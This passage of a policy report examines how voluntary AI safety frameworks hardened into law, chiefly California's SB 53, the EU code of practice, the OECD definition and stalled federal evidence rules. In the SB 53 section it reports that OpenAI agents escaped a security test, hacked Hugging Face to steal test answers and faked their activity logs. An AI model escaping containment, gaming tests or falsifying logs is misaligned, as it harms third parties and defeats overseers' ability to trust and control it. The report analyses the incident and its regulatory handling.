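| Deception | Attorneys general, Federal Trade Commission | Largely | Nine states suing OpenAI, partly over safety claims |
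| Negligence | People who suffer harm, and some states | No | Part of Florida's suit |
| Safe harbour | The company, as a defence | It has no bearing | Narrow in Texas, repealed in Colorado |
| Contract or insurance | Buyers and insurers | No, if the company wants the contract or policy | Depends on what each buyer or insurer demands |

Deception law is therefore the route most likely to discourage developers from making substantive voluntary commitments. It exposes a developer that publishes a detailed safety framework to more legal risk than one that publishes nothing, even though the first is probably more careful. Negligence law and purchasing conditions avoid this problem because they also apply to companies that have made no promises. Similarly, a country could not avoid FATF's list by refusing to endorse the standards.

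Even then, those under pressure may do only what the enforcer can see. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work arguing that FATF's listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still impose economic costs on them. An insurer that checks whether a developer has a safety framework, but not what is in it, would encourage developers to respond the same way.

A legislature can require every large developer to publish a framework, as California has. Under such a law, a company can no longer reduce its legal risk by promising nothing, though it can still do so by wording its framework carefully.

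## When does guidance become binding law?

The safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves became a legal duty in California within about two years. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and other companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to follow. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which created the duty, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. This change is the fullest example in AI of hardening, the process by which non-binding guidance becomes a binding rule.

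The legislators acknowledged that they were building on voluntary practice. In the bill's text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to codify the voluntary commitments and put companies on a level playing field, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*.

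The law also grew out of a second piece of guidance. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), endorsed no particular bill and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". It came out in June 2025, and the legislature passed SB 53 three months later.

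### What California copied, added and left out

| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Danger thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets them |
| Changes to the framework | Make them public and give reasons | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Test results for a new model | No deadline | Publish a summary by the day of release |
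| Outside testers | Explain how they take part, if at all | Say how far they took part |
| Risk above the company's limit | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
| Serious incidents | Nothing | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers or violations |
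| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the attorney general can bring |

SB 53's deadline for test results would have settled much of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google called "experimental" to explain why it had no model card. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have struggled to argue that it gave the model to hundreds of millions of people mainly to evaluate it.

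The law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. A company that promises in its framework to withhold such a model must keep the promise, but it can delete the promise if it publishes a justification. Anthropic did this with its promise to pause unilaterally, two months after the law took effect. The new duty to explain changes would have applied to the revisions that xAI and Google DeepMind made without explanation.

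Legislators also removed provisions before the bill passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine American and international texts, recounts that a duty to hire outside evaluators was added in July 2025 and dropped before the final vote. Opponents were well organised by then. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes two new political funds that aimed to discourage AI regulation, one of them Meta's, and lobbyists hired by OpenAI. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. The new rules cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and everyone else must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

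SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI counted three models above that computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Companies seldom publish the figure, so these are estimates, and outsiders cannot easily tell whom the law covers. The revenue test probably also excludes several of the Seoul signatories that never published a framework, such as Inflection and 01.AI. SB 53 therefore did little to get more companies to adopt frameworks, and any effect must come from making the companies that have them follow them.

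### The first year

The state has not made most of the evidence on this public. Companies send their incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the office does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. Most of what outsiders know about 2026 comes from two disputes about OpenAI.

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for California's AI safety law. The company promised to assess each new model on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three on each. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of at least three violations. None of OpenAI's three major releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra in September,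 came with the promised tiers.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under its older, voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for hacking ability. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy does not cover loss of control. SB 53 requires a company to summarise, at release, the assessments it made under its legal framework. OpenAI either assigned the tiers without publishing them or failed to follow its framework by not assigning them. Its best defence is probably that the older assessments count. It hinted at this when it described the new document as an explanation of how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements.

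If the accusation is right, the law changed what OpenAI wrote before it changed what the company did, which is the decoupling Goodman and Jinks described in human rights treaties. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of the smallest covered company's annual revenue. The bigger difference from the Gemini dispute is that a public official can now demand an answer in court, whereas PauseAI could only write an open letter.

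The second dispute concerns the hack of Hugging Face. Between June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that about 700 agents took part. A state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

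The law's short list of reportable incidents covers deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm on a catastrophic scale, and models that deceive their developer to get round its monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state's reading is open to argument, because the agents faked parts of their activity logs and the test was about hacking, not deception. But nobody died, and the state may have thought the risk of catastrophe had not risen enough.

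The public learned of the hack because OpenAI disclosed it and let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. The company limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Voluntary disclosure produced more information than the law did, though on the company's terms. Wiener, who had written both bills and was running for Congress, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The audits it required would not have depended on OpenAI's permission.

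At the same hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack. OpenAI now wants the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The most thorough study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026. It calls SB 53 a critical first step whose purpose is to generate evidence for later policy. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that it does not now. The report's summary gives no figures on compliance. Two of the writers are also close to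 the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group that inspired it and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives reports under the law.

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The accusation against OpenAI fits this prediction, since it came from a watchdog comparing public documents. A company that assigned every tier and invented the results would be much harder to catch.

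### Europe wrote the law first

In the European Union, the binding law came before the guidance. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, but it gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, supplies that detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance another way.

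Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so it was willing to make promises that no regulator would use to judge it.

From 2 August 2026 the Act allowed the Commission to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

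The code asks for somewhat more than SB 53. It generally requires outside evaluation, unless the model resembles one already known to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. According to CSIS, companies thought even this went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting on technical safety measures, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The code also requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Hugging Face hack looks much closer to such a breach than to anything on California's list.

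The code may also be shaping what companies write for American regulators. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names the same four risks as the code, including harmful manipulation, which is not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably wrote one document to satisfy both the code and California's law.

CSIS doubts, though, that Europe simply exported its rules. The same few companies, campaigners and academics took part in each process. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead the code's work on transparency and co-wrote the California report. An Oxford study that CSIS cites found that the code matched much of what companies had already promised. The frameworks and the laws drew on each other, so it is hard to say which came first for a given clause.

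### A definition that others could copy

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cannot fine anyone, but its definition of an AI system is now part of EU law. Its members adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised the definition in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The Commission's first draft had defined AI by listing programming techniques. The final Act follows the OECD almost word for word, describing a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The definition has legal force because it helps decide which products the Act covers.

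California's SB 53 uses much the same wording as the OECD. It defines an AI model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and it keeps the phrases about explicit or implicit objectives and physical or virtual environments.

The OECD's definition was the easiest kind of guidance to turn into binding law. Legislators who need a definition have reason to coordinate, because companies that sell in several countries would rather deal with one definition than three, and few companies lose much by accepting the OECD's. Nobody had to change how they built or tested a model. The example shows that unenforced guidance can set the terms of a law, but it is weak evidence of whether an issuer can get a more burdensome recommendation into one.

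### The American courts' stalled rules

The federal judiciary has tried to turn its concerns about AI into binding rules and has nearly given up. Rules of evidence bind every federal court, unlike the judiciary's policy on assigning cases. An advisory committee of the Judicial Conference drafts the rules, the Supreme Court adopts them, and Congress can block them.

The committee began studying AI in 2023 and considered two problems, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts in its letter to Senator Grassley. The first was whether courts need new rules to detect deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images. The committee had not decided this when the letter went out in October 2025. The second was what to do when a party offers a machine's conclusions without an expert to explain them. For this, the committee proposed Rule 707, which would hold such evidence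 to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. It published the proposal in August 2025, took comments until February 2026 and scheduled two public hearings.

Law360 reported three reasons officials were close to shelving the project by November 2026: lawyers and judges worried about the burden on litigators, technology was moving much faster than the rule-makers, and they could not agree on how to define AI.

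The OECD's definition would have been a poor fit for the courts. A law on AI companies can use a broad definition and then narrow its scope by revenue or computing power. Under an evidence rule, a judge has to decide whether one particular printout needs extra scrutiny. A broad definition could also cover breathalysers and radar guns, since they too turn inputs into outputs. Rule 707 tried to exempt simple scientific instruments, but judges would still have to decide which instruments count as simple.

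Judges also had less need for a new rule than legislators did. The Administrative Office's letter lists powers judges already have over lawyers who file false material, including sanctions, contempt and referral to disciplinary bodies. The Office reported no pending proposals on AI before the committees on civil, criminal, appellate or bankruptcy rules.

### Does guidance prepare the way for law or delay it?

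People who favour guidance as a first step argue that it tests wording and builds agreement before anyone is bound. California's experience supports this argument. Companies had written frameworks for two years before the legislature required them in SB 53, so legislators had examples to look at and knew that companies could produce them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to convert years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability.

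Sceptics argue that voluntary action makes law look unnecessary. The best-known evidence comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), which used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation and found that companies cut toxic releases more where the threat had grown. Its explanation is a model in which campaigning for a law takes the public time and money, so companies can prevent the campaign by doing just enough of what the public wants.

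Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign to pass it would cost 40. If companies do nothing, people campaign and end up 60 better off. If companies voluntarily deliver 65 of the 100, a law would add only 35, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. Voluntary action prevents the law in this example, but the public is 65 better off instead of 60, and the companies also gain because they avoid the rest of the law.

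That result depends on the public knowing what the companies' safety work is worth. If people think it is worth 65 when it is worth 20, they still do not campaign, and they end up 40 worse off than if the companies had done nothing. The government measured toxic releases, so campaigners could check what companies had done. People who judge AI companies by their published frameworks are much closer to the public that overestimates the safety work.

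The study shows that companies respond to the threat of a law, but not that their response stops the law from passing. Showing that would require comparing similar places where companies did and did not act first. There are too few AI cases for that comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 did not prevent laws in California, New York and Illinois. But CSIS found that bills close to what companies already did had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed. New York dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models, and only Illinois kept a requirement for outside evaluation. Voluntary practice may have limited how demanding the laws became rather than preventing them. Lobbying is an alternative explanation, since the companies openly opposed the stronger provisions.

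A company can also support one law to prevent stricter ones. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the state laws into a federal one and then bar states from passing their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Depending on which provisions Congress copied, that could raise standards across the country or remove Illinois's requirement for outside evaluation.

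The Trump administration has chosen self-regulation at the federal level. When President Trump announced the White House accord in September 2026, he argued that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Duball calls the accord a stopgap and reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, considered a consensus on legislation "elusive" and the House's earlier proposals obsolete. This deadlock predates the accord, but the accord could prolong it by giving opponents of a law something to point to. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called the accord "a start". Investors seemed to hope the hands-off approach would last, since KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found them "ebullient" about it.

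### Which conditions favour hardening?

| Text | Did most of those affected already comply? | Was there workable wording? | Was someone with the power to bind willing to act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Yes, among the largest developers | Yes, because companies write their own | Yes, after one veto | Law in three states |
| OECD definition | Nothing to comply with | Yes | Yes | Part of the EU AI Act |
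| Federal court rules on AI evidence | Unclear | No | Hesitant | Nearly shelved |
| Promise to withhold dangerous models | Rarely tested | No agreed threshold | Not for long | Dropped in New York, absent from SB 53 |

Guidance is most likely to become binding law when the most influential companies already do what the law would require. They then have little reason to fight the law, and may welcome it because it makes rivals that do less pay to comply too. But because these companies already comply, the law changes less, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

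Whether guidance becomes law also depends on its wording. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 avoids most arguments over technical standards by letting each company set its own. The courts could not do the same, because a rule of evidence has to give every judge the same test.

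Finally, someone has to be willing to sign the bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom vetoed one bill, signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later, and described it as a blueprint for other states. Once one state has a law, others can copy it more easily than they can write their own. CSIS suggests that California's final text had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed.

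By these conditions, the bills before Congress in December 2026 are unlikely to become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would let stronger state laws stand. The MONITOR Act would also make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

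A government power to block models goes well beyond what companies have agreed to so far. In June Trahan co-sponsored a milder draft with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, that largely followed the state laws and would have suspended the states' power to regulate AI development for three years. The summer's hacks probably explain part of the change, since they gave legislators a reason to ask for more than companies had volunteered, but the president remained opposed. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses. Its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, and Trump could still veto it.
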